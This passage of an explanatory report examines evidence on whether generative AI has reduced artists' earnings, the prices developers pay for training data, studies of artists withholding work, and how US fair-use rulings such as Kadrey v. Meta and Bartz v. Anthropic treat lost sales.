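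| Jiang and colleagues, October 2025 to January 2026 | 378 | Contacts and social media, with checks | Has AI reduced your income? | 54% yes |

### Who chooses to answer

None of these surveys used a random sample. Artists who have lost commissions have more reason to answer a survey about AI than those who haven't. Because of this self-selection, the share of respondents reporting lost work is probably higher than the share among all artists.

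In the photographers' survey, about 350 people, or 58% of respondents, said they had lost work. The share for the whole association would be 12% if none of the 2,400 members who didn't reply had lost work, and 92% if all of them had. Between these extremes, if photographers who had lost work were twice as likely to reply as those who hadn't, the share would be about 41%.

A survey's invitation can make self-selection worse. The invitation for the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration* began by listing harms some people were already seeing, including "reduced fees" and "unauthorised use of creative work". The association also explained that it wanted decision-makers to understand what was happening. This is an open and reasonable way to gather evidence for a campaign, but an illustrator who has had no trouble with AI may well stop reading before taking part.

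Checking portfolios keeps out impostors but doesn't prevent self-selection. Jiang and colleagues warn that presenting their survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong negative views. In their sample, 99% disliked generative AI, while in a survey behind Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), 85.6% of working creatives were positive about it. Adobe sells AI tools and surveyed a broader range of creative work, but a gap this large also shows how much the answers depend on who takes part. Although the Japanese survey's 24,991 responses make random error tiny, they could still come from an unrepresentative group.

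Artists also have to guess why they lost a job. A client who has cut his budget may say he is using AI, and when a client generates a picture without asking anyone for a quote, no artist knows there was a job to lose. The surveys could therefore overstate or understate the number of commissions lost to AI. Still, about 250 illustrators and 350 photographers reported such losses in the two British surveys alone, so the evidence goes beyond a few anecdotes.

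### Lost jobs and yearly income

An illustrator who paints five covers a month at £600 each earns £36,000 a year. If one publisher replaces her with AI for one cover, she loses at most 1.7% of that income. Another illustrator might lose half her covers, and both would answer yes to a survey asking whether they had lost work to AI.

The first illustrator might also fill the gap with another job, so her yearly income doesn't fall. This could explain how photographers reported both larger losses and higher income. Suppose a photographer earned £50,000 last year, then lost £15,000 of work to AI but found £20,000 of new work. Her income rose 10%, but she can still truthfully report a £15,000 loss. How much AI cost her depends on whether she could have done both sets of jobs. If she had time for only one, AI cost her little or nothing.

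The rise in income has other possible explanations. Photographers who had closed their businesses were unlikely to answer the survey, and different members may have replied in each year. PhotoWorkout suggests that those still in business took on more commercial work to compensate, but offers no data.

Surveys that ask about income directly can also mislead. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) summarises a report on illustrators, which found that median earnings rose for full-timers in the US and UK but fell for others, and that more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field. An illustrator who loses enough commissions to need a second job may stop counting as full-time, so the full-time median can rise while illustrators as a whole do worse.

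### US artists' earnings up to 2024

National statistics avoid most of the self-selection, because the government chooses whom to ask and doesn't present its questions as a survey about AI. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses national data from 2017 to 2024 in a difference-in-differences analysis. It compares US artistic occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

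The wage and employment data come from two sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects data on payroll jobs and wages from employers, so its figures leave out the self-employed. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks households, so it includes freelancers.

To measure exposure, the study uses an existing index of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives some of the scores:

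| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors | About 0.50 |
| Craft artists | About 0.27 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that AI could replace 70% of composers, because the index also counts tasks in which AI only helps.

Makridis found no sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations. In the payroll data, the estimates were slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the household data, earnings in exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023 but lost part of that gain in 2024. The employment results were somewhat worse. Some versions of the analysis showed weaker employment growth in exposed occupations in 2023, but others didn't.

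Hours changed more clearly than pay. Artists in exposed occupations began working longer hours in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that AI may have led to more drafts, experiments and coordination without higher pay. Longer hours for the same pay would lower hourly income. For example, an artist who earns $40,000 makes $20 an hour over 2,000 hours, but about $19 over 2,100. However, ChatGPT can't have caused much of the 2022 increase, because it came out only a month before the year ended.

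The pandemic and the 2023 actors' strike also complicate the comparison. Actors and dancers are among the least exposed artists, and the pandemic had closed most of their workplaces. Their recovery could make the exposed occupations look worse, while the strike could have the opposite effect and hide losses among animators or composers. The net effect is unclear.

The exposure index is also a weak measure for visual artists because it measures what language models can do, while illustrators mainly compete with image generators. A similar measure in Siddiq and Zhang's study of Upwork gave logo design a score of zero. If the index ranks visual artists' exposure inaccurately, any real effect will tend to look smaller.

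The results are also imprecise. Makridis says in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that "the standard errors were high" and that the research covers the early days of generative AI. The study is good evidence against a collapse in artists' earnings by 2024, but it can't rule out a loss of a few per cent.

### The 200,000 lost creative jobs

In late September 2026, news outlets reported that the US had lost more than 200,000 creative and media jobs since 2022. Some blamed AI outright, as in the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*. The figure comes from *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026), a much more cautious analysis of official employment data. Politano writes that it is "extremely difficult" to prove how many jobs AI has eliminated, a caveat that Gil (2026) repeated in *Creative Jobs Have Plummeted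 Amid the AI Boom*.

The job losses themselves are not in much doubt. Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, reports roughly 189,000 jobs lost in film and sound recording, broadcasting and streaming, and publishing, which is close to Politano's separate count. Florida, the urbanist who popularised the term "creative class", told Gioino he wasn't sure Politano's numbers were right.

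These counts cover everyone on the payroll of a creative business, including a film studio's accountants and electricians, but exclude a self-employed illustrator who paints covers for a publisher. They therefore measure how creative industries are doing, and only indirectly how artists are doing.

Nearly half of the lost jobs were in film and sound recording, which had several problems besides AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* cites strikes as one cause of the decline in film production jobs, which have recently been about 100,000 below their October 2022 peak. Axios (2026) adds the end of the streaming boom, mergers, and productions leaving the US. According to Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), streaming services spent more on new programmes than subscriptions covered, then cut their budgets sharply.

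Publishing accounts for more than 70,000 of the losses in Politano's analysis, and newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades. In advertising, according to Otis College, clients moved money from television, radio and print to digital formats that are shorter and cheaper to make, and large agencies then merged. None of these analyses isolates the effect of interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, which made borrowing more expensive for media companies.

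Politano's best evidence for an effect of AI is that every digital part of the arts lost jobs while in-person entertainment grew. Gioino puts that growth at about 67,000 jobs in performing arts and spectator sports. But the pandemic would have produced a similar contrast without AI. Theatres and stadiums were still rehiring in 2022, while Axios describes a hiring bubble in the information industries, followed by job cuts.

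The timing also doesn't fit well with AI as the main cause. Politano finds that losses stayed at around 50,000 a year, although AI tools improved enormously between 2022 and 2026. If AI had caused most of the losses from the start, they should have grown as the tools improved. Losses have accelerated in recent months, which would fit a growing effect of AI, but a few months of data aren't enough to tell.

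Subtracting film and publishing from the total leaves perhaps 30,000 lost jobs, in areas such as broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, where Politano considers the recent downturn unusual. These losses may have other causes, and AI may also have removed jobs in film and publishing, so the 30,000 is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI. But the evidence does not justify attributing most of the 200,000 to AI.

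Otis College goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that AI "is not responsible" for the decline in California. The state lost about 114,000 creative jobs, or 14%, between late 2022 and 2025. The researchers attribute half of this loss to national trends in creative industries and half to conditions in California. They then show that the sectors where California did worse than the rest of the country were not the ones most exposed to AI. This is useful evidence about the California half. But if AI had removed the same share of jobs in every state, those losses would all be in the national half, which this comparison doesn't cover.

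The college also found that the most exposed creative occupations had grown faster than the rest of the economy. Its list includes software developers, whose growth could hide losses among illustrators. The college trains artists and designers, so it has some interest in a reassuring answer.

### Adobe's count of job adverts

Adobe reports that US job adverts for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from roughly 10,500 to 11,300. It interprets this as evidence that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing creative workers.

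Adobe's comparison doesn't show that creative hiring rose, because Adobe changed its data source between the two dates. The September job adverts came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the April ones came from the research firm Revelio Labs. The 8% difference could easily arise because the sources cover different employers or classify jobs differently. Hiring also varies with the season. Adobe acknowledges the change of method and that adverts are not the same as hires, but still lists "Creative hiring is up" as its first key finding.

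Adobe's interviews and surveys are more informative, partly because some findings are awkward for Adobe. Several creatives said they were doing less social media work because clients now generated it themselves. Deadlines for some pitches had shrunk from weeks to days.

### Why surveys and statistics differ

The surveys and national employment figures seem to conflict partly because losses can be common among artists but have only a small effect on average earnings. In the Japanese survey, 12% of respondents reported a substantial loss, but this implied an average loss of only 2–7%. A similar loss among US artists could be too small for Makridis to detect.

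Broad occupational categories dilute losses further. US statistics put illustrators in the same category as painters and sculptors. If illustrators earned a third of that group's income and their earnings fell by 6% while the others' stayed the same, the group's average would fall by only 2%. The freelance platform studies, which look at narrower groups, did find losses. But nobody has yet separated illustrators from painters in the national data to see whether the broad category explains the difference.

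Payroll data also miss freelancers, who seem to have done worse than employees. In Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*, freelancers and the self-employed reported less job security and lower earnings. Researchers have tested this explanation more directly than the others. Makridis used the household survey, which includes the self-employed, and still found no general fall in earnings through 2024. Missing freelancers may therefore explain why payroll figures look better than artists' own accounts, but not why the household survey does too.

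Even the household survey could miss some losses, because it records a person's main job but counts earnings from all jobs. An illustrator who replaced lost commissions with evening shifts in a bar could still appear as an artist with steady earnings and longer hours, roughly the pattern Makridis found. To test this, researchers would need different data that separates artistic income from other income.

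Losses may also be concentrated in particular kinds of work. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that her publishing clients strongly opposed AI but that she saw it increasingly often in advertising. Artists who sold directly to the public said that many customers rejected AI pictures. AI could therefore affect an illustrator of social media posts and an illustrator of children's books very differently, even though government statistics put them in the same occupation. Platform studies have compared some types of work, but the national studies haven't.

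Surveys of working artists leave out people who never become artists, which can make average earnings look better because beginners usually earn less. A video editor told Otis College, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and had been encouraged to use AI tools instead. The college says the loss of junior jobs is "not yet happening at scale".

In *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) compared payroll jobs in film, publishing and broadcasting from 2018 to 2024 with the number of job adverts asking for AI skills. This is the closest thing to a test of AI's effect on employment in these industries. After late 2022, more of these adverts tended to go with weak or falling employment among the youngest and oldest workers and those without degrees. For prime-age workers and graduates, the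 relationship was still positive, though weaker than before.

This pattern fits a loss of entry-level jobs, but Palmedo and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. They left out design firms and independent artists because the statistics combine those groups with lawyers and spectator sports. They don't follow individual workers, so they can't tell whether a young person failed to find a first job or chose another career. Adobe estimates that 12 million Americans are training for creative work, so beginners are more likely to be held back by a shortage of jobs than by a lack of interest.

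Finally, Makridis's earnings data end in 2024, while the British surveys date from 2026. The share of photographers reporting lost work was 30% in September 2024, according to 1854 Photography, compared with 58% in January 2026. Artists' earnings may have held up until 2024 and fallen since. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the household comparison with data from 2025 and 2026, using a measure of exposure to image generators.

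## What artists lose when their work is used for training

Surveys and sales data measure what artists lose when customers choose AI, but artists can also lose money when their work is copied for training. Besides missing out on a licence fee, an artist who stops posting pictures to keep them out of training sets may lose clients who would have found her through them. If customers use a model trained on her work to imitate her, she may also lose sales because of the copying, which makes training harm hard to separate from substitution harm.

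### What developers pay for training data

Licence prices for pictures are low. The Decoder's *Tech giants are on a billion-dollar shopping spree for AI training data*, which summarises reporting by Reuters, gives prices of 5 cents to $1 per photo for large technology companies. The data company Defined.ai quotes $1 to $2 per image. Kaptur's *The Hidden Economy Behind AI Data Licensing Takes Center Stage* puts bulk photo licences lower, at 1 to 25 cents. At these prices, our illustrator's forty pictures would bring in between 40 cents and $80, a small fraction of the £600 she earns from one book cover.

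Developers pay much more for books. In 2024 HarperCollins agreed to let an unnamed company, reportedly Microsoft, train on some of its older non-fiction titles if the authors opted in. Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024) reports a fee of $5,000 per book, split between author and publisher. Fortune (2024) gives the price as $2,500 for up to three years of use, which matches one party's half of that fee. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists the prices below for music and video.

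| Work | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Photo, bulk licence | 1–25 cents |
| Photo, large technology companies | 5 cents–$1 |
| Image from Defined.ai | $1–2 |
| Independent music track | €0.30–2 |
| Video | $1–4 a minute |
| HarperCollins book | $5,000, shared by author and publisher |

Artists often receive only part of the fees paid to license training data, or nothing. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) compiles 73 publicly announced data deals. The parties disclosed no amount for 57 of them, and the rest total about $677 million. Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the works, and only one of those included a figure, $2,500. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas similarly found that the original creators received money in 7 of 24 major deals. The discussion site Reddit earns about $60 million a year from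 Google, according to Quartz (2026), but Jia and colleagues report that the volunteers who wrote the posts got none of Reddit's licensing money.

Stock-picture sites pay contributors little for the use of their work in training. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) describes a contributor who calculated a median payment of $0.0069 per image from Shutterstock's fund, or about 28 cents for forty images. In September 2026, Adobe paid contributors a bonus for works it had considered for training its Firefly models. It also lowered the minimum payout from $25 to $1 for three months, which suggests that many of the bonuses were small. Adobe bases the bonus partly on the number of licences sold for those works over the year, so a photographer who loses sales to AI pictures may also get a smaller bonus.

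These prices are only a rough guide to what an unpaid artist lost. She could have licensed the same pictures to several developers, so her total loss may be several times the price of one licence. Prices might also be higher if developers could not take similar pictures from the web for free. But a developer that had to pay might have licensed someone else's pictures instead, in which case she lost no fee.

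### Why one picture is worth so little

A developer has little reason to pay much for any one picture, because it can train on the others. Our illustrator's forty pictures would make up 0.000002% of a training set of two billion. Each extra picture also tends to improve a model less than the one before it.

As an invented example, suppose a model becomes $10 million more valuable each time the developer doubles the number of training pictures. A collection of N pictures is then worth

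$10 million × log₂(N)

Two billion pictures are worth about $309 million by this formula, but one more picture adds only $10 million ÷ (N × ln 2), or about 0.7 cents, where N is the number of pictures. If the developer paid 0.7 cents for every picture, it would spend about $14 million, less than 5% of the collection's value.

An artist who negotiates alone can withhold only her own forty pictures, so she can't expect more than about 29 cents for all of them. If every artist negotiated together, they could withhold the entire collection and ask for up to $309 million, or about 15 cents per picture. The collection can therefore be valuable and important even though the price of one picture is low. This also helps explain why companies with large archives get paid when individual artists do not.

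One way to divide the larger sum is the *Shapley value*, which averages how much value a work adds to the collection across every order in which the developer could have assembled it. A picture adds a lot if it comes early and almost nothing if it comes last, and the averages for all the works add up to the value of the whole collection. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) mentions a royalty scheme of this kind as a possible solution.

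Even at 15 cents per picture, a licence can cost more to arrange than it is worth. If a developer needs $20 of staff time to find an artist, agree terms and pay her, it won't do so for forty pictures worth $6 in total. A ProMarket article makes a similar argument about training language models, concluding that "Licensing does not scale." This objection applies most strongly to separate deals with each artist, since a stock site or publisher can license thousands of works at once.

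Some works are worth far more than the average. A developer may pay extra for clear photographs of a rare disease, for example.

### The Anthropic settlement

In July 2026 a US judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic between the AI company Anthropic and the copyright owners of 482,460 books. It pays about $3,000 per book before costs and fees. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) awards the lawyers $101.6 million and sets aside about $21 million for expenses and other payments. That leaves about $2,855 per book, before interest. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April 2026, so the figure could rise to about $3,130 if the rest go unclaimed. If an author and a publisher both hold rights to a book, they share the money.

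The settlement payment is close in size to a HarperCollins licence, but it is not a fee for training. The settlement covers books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic states that it did not use those datasets to train any of its commercially released language models. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge had earlier distinguished training on legally bought books from using pirated ones.

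The settlement amount is also weak evidence of how useful a book is for training. The court judged whether the amount was fair by comparing it with the damages that copyright law allows, which usually start at $750 per work. Books qualified only if their owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners can still sue over what Anthropic's models write, so the settlement does not resolve any claim for sales lost to AI text.

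### Photographers who stopped uploading

Peukert and colleagues studied photographers on Unsplash, a site that lets anyone use most of its pictures for free. In August 2020 Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train commercial AI. The photographers received no payment and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts. The researchers compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 others who had suitable pictures that Unsplash did not include.

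Before the release, the photographers in the dataset uploaded about 2.9 pictures a month. Afterwards they uploaded about 1.1 fewer relative to the comparison group, a fall of 38%. Photographers who advertised that they were available for hire cut back by about 1.6 pictures a month, and the rest cut back by 0.7.

Much of the drop in uploads happened before good image generators were widely available. Uploads had fallen by 34% before Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and the fall then grew to 49%. AI pictures can't have taken many sales from these photographers in 2020 or 2021, so the early fall is unusually good evidence of a reaction to training alone. Some photographers may still have stopped uploading because they expected AI to compete with them later.

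The size of the effect is less certain, because the two groups already differed before the release. Unsplash chose pictures almost at random from those that qualified, so photographers with many suitable pictures were more likely to have one in the dataset. Photographers in the dataset uploaded about three pictures a month, and the comparison group about one. Suppose both groups lost interest in the site and cut their uploads by 40%. Photographers in the dataset would upload 1.2 fewer pictures a month and the comparison group 0.4 fewer, so the researchers would measure a fall of 0.8, or 27%, even if the dataset had no effect. Uploads in both groups had been fairly steady for 18 months before the release, which makes this explanation less likely.

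Peukert and colleagues also found no change in how often the same photographers posted on Instagram, which suggests the photographers had not simply lost interest in photography. However, this check covers only 1,084 people and probably over-represents less active users.

Few photographers left Unsplash completely. By May 2023, the share of accounts that had disappeared was less than one percentage point higher among photographers with a picture in the dataset than in the comparison group. Photographers in the dataset were three times as likely as the comparison group to join Unsplash+, a paid programme whose licence forbids AI training. Some may therefore have earned more from their pictures after cutting back on free uploads.

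### Fear of copying on DeviantArt

DeviantArt is an online gallery where artists show their work and sell downloads, subscriptions and commissions. On 11 November 2022 it launched an image generator called DreamUp and included artists' pictures in AI training data by default. After two days of protest, it said it would exclude pictures unless artists opted in. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, leaving out artists who used AI. After the launch, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works than if they had followed the craft makers' trend. At their earlier rate of 1.4 works a month, that is about one work fewer every three months.

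The digital artists might have posted less because they feared copying or because AI pictures were already competing with theirs. To separate these explanations, Lin looked at 1,467 artists who also had professional accounts on Instagram. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Posts on DeviantArt | Posts on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| AI competition makes artists produce less | Fall | Fall |
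| Artists move to Instagram | Fall | Rise |
| Artists keep working but withhold pictures from DeviantArt | Fall | No change |

Among these artists, posts fell by 24% on DeviantArt. The estimated fall on Instagram was 6%, which could easily be due to chance. This fits the last explanation best. Lin infers that artists withheld work because they worried about copying.

Competition could still explain the result if it was stronger on DeviantArt than on Instagram. DreamUp users might have filled DeviantArt with AI pictures and drawn viewers away from other artists there. Lin found no clear fall in views or downloads per picture, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a quarter in views. Kim and colleagues did find a large loss of attention on Pixiv.

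The artists may also have been protesting. Posting on Instagram instead of DeviantArt gives little protection from copying, because developers can collect public pictures from many sites. Artists also kept posting less even after DeviantArt changed its default. Lin describes similar behaviour on another art site, LOFTER, where Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists posted 40–50% less after the site added an AI generator. Artists there continued to post less even after LOFTER removed the generator.

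Withdrawal could cost an artist more than the missing licence fee. Suppose our illustrator gets ten £600 commissions a year from people who find her on DeviantArt. If she posts 21% less and these commissions fall by the same proportion, she loses £1,260 a year. Her actual loss might be much smaller, because clients can still see her older pictures. Neither Lin nor Peukert and colleagues measured commissions or total income. Lin found no clear change in the prices artists charged for high-resolution downloads, but only 252 artists sold enough of them to be included in that test.

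An artist who withdraws her work from training does little to protect herself from competition, because one artist's pictures barely affect an image generator. The generator might get worse only if very many artists withdrew their work.

### Imitating a named author

Training on one person's work matters most when somebody wants to imitate that person. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how well AI could imitate individual authors. In the study, 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The writers received a description of what should happen in the passage, notes on the author's style and 20 sample excerpts.

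The researchers then produced AI passages in two ways. First, they gave three AI models the same instructions and samples as the writers. Second, they used *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised collection. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into short excerpts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a plain description of each excerpt, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They kept the original passages that the human writers had to imitate out of the training data.

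The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared AI and human passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| Readers | Closer to the author's style, instructions only | Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned | Better written, instructions only | Better written, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 74% | 27% | 58% |
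| General readers | 51% | 80% | 57% | 70% |

The paper's main results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. When trained writers judged style, the odds ratio was 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Because judges chose one passage from each pair, this ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage, so 8.16 means they chose it about 74% of the time. The "instructions only" figures above are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

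Imitation was also cheap. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, excluding the price of the books. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody would still have to turn into a coherent novel. Authors with more published work were no easier to imitate, so a short career offers little protection.

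These results come from comparing AI imitations with human ones, so they do not show that readers prefer AI to the original authors. A talented young writer may also do better in her own voice than in Rushdie's. The passages were short, and readers did not have to pay for them. Readers might prefer a real Atwood novel to a book they know is AI-generated, even if they couldn't tell the difference in a blind test.

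The experiment measured preferences rather than sales, and it did not cover visual artists. The Pixiv and DeviantArt studies don't fill this gap, because they compare broad groups of artists. If customers imitate a few illustrators heavily, those illustrators could lose many commissions without much effect on the group's average. A better test would compare, over time, the commissions of artists whose names often appear in prompts with those of equally popular artists whose names rarely do.

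### How much lost work depends on training

Suppose our illustrator earned £36,000 a year before image generators and now earns £30,000 (both figures are invented). To find out how much of the £6,000 loss came from training on her pictures, we would need to know what she would have earned if developers had trained on something else.

| Situation | Her yearly income | Additional loss |
|---|---|---|
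| No image generators | £36,000 | None |
| Generators trained only on licensed and public-domain pictures | £32,000 | £4,000 |
| Generators also trained on unlicensed pictures, but not hers | £30,100 | £1,900 |
| Generators trained on her pictures too | £30,000 | £100 |

In this example, she would have kept only £100 more if developers had left out only her work, and £2,000 more if they had left out all unlicensed work. She would have lost the other £4,000 even if every developer had asked permission, because image generators would still exist.

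The £100 step is probably close to zero for most artists, but researchers would struggle to measure it. The direct method is to retrain the model without her pictures and see whether its output changes. For a large model this is very expensive, and random variation between training runs could easily hide the effect of forty pictures. Developers also often don't know whose work they used. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% had missing licence information.

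Removing one artist's work at a time from the training data can also understate what artists contribute together. If ten illustrators paint foxes in a similar style, the model may draw foxes equally well without any one illustrator's work, so each appears to contribute nothing. With all ten removed, it may draw foxes badly. The artists as a group could therefore have a strong claim that training on their work cost them commissions, even if none could show that her own pictures made a difference.

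The £1,900 step depends on how much worse licensed-only generators are at the work clients need. In the earlier book-cover example, an editor would try AI first if it succeeded more than about 8% of the time. Suppose an unlicensed generator produces a usable cover 40% of the time. If a licensed-only generator managed 20%, half of the covers artists lose would depend on unlicensed training. If it managed only 5%, the editor wouldn't try it, so all of the lost covers would depend on unlicensed training.

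Licensed-only generators can do some commercial work, since Adobe and Shutterstock both offer them to customers. CommonCanvas, from researchers at Cornell, also used only about 3.5% as many pictures as Stability AI. But this does not show how often clients would accept pictures from these generators in place of an illustrator's. Researchers could measure that by giving editors the same briefs and comparing how often they still hired a person after trying each kind of generator.

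Adobe's bonus scheme also complicates the comparison, because Adobe considers contributors' AI-generated pictures for training, as well as their photographs and illustrations. Contributors may have made some of those pictures with generators that other companies trained without permission. A developer can therefore have a licence for every picture it uses and still benefit indirectly from unlicensed training.

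The last step could be much larger than £100 for an artist whom customers imitate by name. In the writing experiment, fine-tuning AI on an author's books increased how often general readers preferred its style from 51% to 80%. These readers already slightly preferred AI prose on writing quality without fine-tuning, at 57%, and that rate rose less, to 70%.

Even those increases may not come entirely from the author's own books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed many of the clichés typical of AI writing, and training on any good novelist might do the same. They did not fine-tune a model on other authors and then ask it to imitate Atwood, which would have separated the two effects. The fine-tuned results also cover fewer authors and only one of the three models. GPT-4o's original training data may have included the authors' books, so the "instructions only" results do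 not show what AI could do without them. All the models date from 2024, and today's much stronger ones may need less fine-tuning to write well.

Customers can also imitate an artist without training a model on her work. The "instructions only" models had 20 excerpts from each author in their instructions, and general readers found their imitations about as faithful to the author's style as the human ones. Someone who wants a picture in our illustrator's style can similarly give a generator a few examples from her website, even if its developer never trained on them.

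## How copyright law treats lost sales

Copyright gives an artist no claim over a lost sale alone. In the United States, however, courts can consider lost sales when deciding whether a developer was allowed to copy her pictures for training. Most of the legal argument about AI competition concerns this question.

An artist who sues an AI developer must first show that the developer copied her work without permission. The developer will then usually argue that the copying was fair use, which the judge assesses by weighing four factors in US copyright law. The table shows how Judge Vince Chhabria applied them in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a 2025 case in the Northern District of California in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books.

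| Factor | What the judge considers | Result in Kadrey |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Whether the copier did something new with the work, and whether the use was commercial | Favoured Meta, because a language model has many uses that a novel does not |
| Nature of the work | Whether the work is creative or mainly functional | Favoured the authors, but carried little weight |
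| Amount used | Whether the copier took more than its purpose justified | Favoured Meta, although it copied whole books |
| Effect on the market | Whether the copying harms the market for, or value of, the copied work | Favoured Meta, because the authors offered too little evidence |

Lawyers call a use *transformative* if it gives the copied work a new purpose or character instead of replacing it. Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, even though Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. But courts don't give the fair use factors equal weight. The Supreme Court has called the fourth, market harm, "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use", and Chhabria thought that enough of it could defeat even a highly transformative use.

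### Three kinds of market harm

Chhabria described three ways training might harm the market for a copied work. The table applies them to our illustrator, who lost a £600 commission to an AI cover that doesn't resemble any of her pictures.

| Kind of harm | What the evidence must show | Could the lost £600 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Output that replaces a particular work | The model can produce her picture, or something close enough to infringe, and people could use that instead | No, because the cover copies nothing |
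| Lost licence fees for training | Developers pay for such licences or probably would, and the judge accepts that these fees count | No, because a training fee is separate from the commission |
| Market dilution | Competing output substantially reduces demand for the copied works, or is likely to, and the copying makes this worse | Possibly, but she lost an order for new work and not a sale of a copied picture |

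The plaintiffs in Kadrey v. Meta failed to show that Llama could replace their books. Meta's expert tried to make the models reproduce the books and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 in 60% of tests, using the model that was best at reproducing the books. Judge Chhabria compared this with Google Books, where searchers could find scattered snippets adding up to 16% of a book and the appeals court still saw no significant harm.

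Judges disagree about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Chhabria refused to count them because the argument is circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so if that counted, the owner would win on market harm every time. Judge William Alsup also refused to count them in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. But Bibas (2025) ruled for the copyright owner in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, a case about a legal search engine. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, notes that harm to the market for AI training data was part of Bibas's reasoning. The U.S. Copyright Office also thinks lost fees should count where developers could realistically buy licences.

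The circularity argument is strongest when nobody sells the licence in question. Developers now buy training licences for pictures, books and music, so an owner can point to real prices. A New York appeals court accepted a similar argument from owners in 1994, when it counted as a loss the fees that the oil company Texaco would have paid to photocopy scientific articles. The same court held in 2006 that lost fees for a transformative use do not count. In New York, whether lost training fees count may therefore depend on how transformative the judge thinks training is.

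For most visual artists, little money depends on this argument, because developers pay so little for pictures.

### Why commissions fit dilution badly

The fourth factor concerns the market for "the copyrighted work", meaning a work the developer copied. When a publisher generates a cover instead of hiring our illustrator, she loses no sales of her existing pictures. Nobody can have copied the cover she would have painted, because it doesn't exist.

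She could try to connect the commission to her existing work. If the publisher might otherwise have paid to reuse her old painting of a fox in a red coat, the AI cover competes with that painting. If the job was a second picture of the same fox, she could argue that it belonged to the market for works derived from the first. But most clients want something new, so she would have to persuade a judge that her portfolio and her future commissions share a market.

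Stock photographers and novelists have a simpler argument because they sell finished works. A business that licenses an AI picture of a tennis ball may have chosen it over a photograph that was in the training set. The dilution argument therefore fits the losses Goldberg and Lam measured on a stock-image site better than it fits losses on Upwork.

Chhabria's reasoning might still help illustrators. He saw copyright's purpose as preserving people's incentive to create, and an illustrator who gets no commissions has less reason to keep painting. He also gave images as an example of a market that AI might greatly affect. But the thirteen authors in Kadrey all sold finished works, so he didn't need to decide whether lost commissions count.

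### The schoolchildren analogy

Alsup and Chhabria, judges in the same federal district, issued their conflicting rulings within two days of each other in June 2025. On 23 June, Alsup ruled in *Bartz* that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). The ruling on the pirated library led to the $1.5 billion settlement.

Alsup rejected the argument that competition from AI text counted against Anthropic. He compared it to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" could produce an "explosion of competing works". A child who learns from a novel may grow up to write a rival one, and copyright doesn't entitle the first novelist to compensation.

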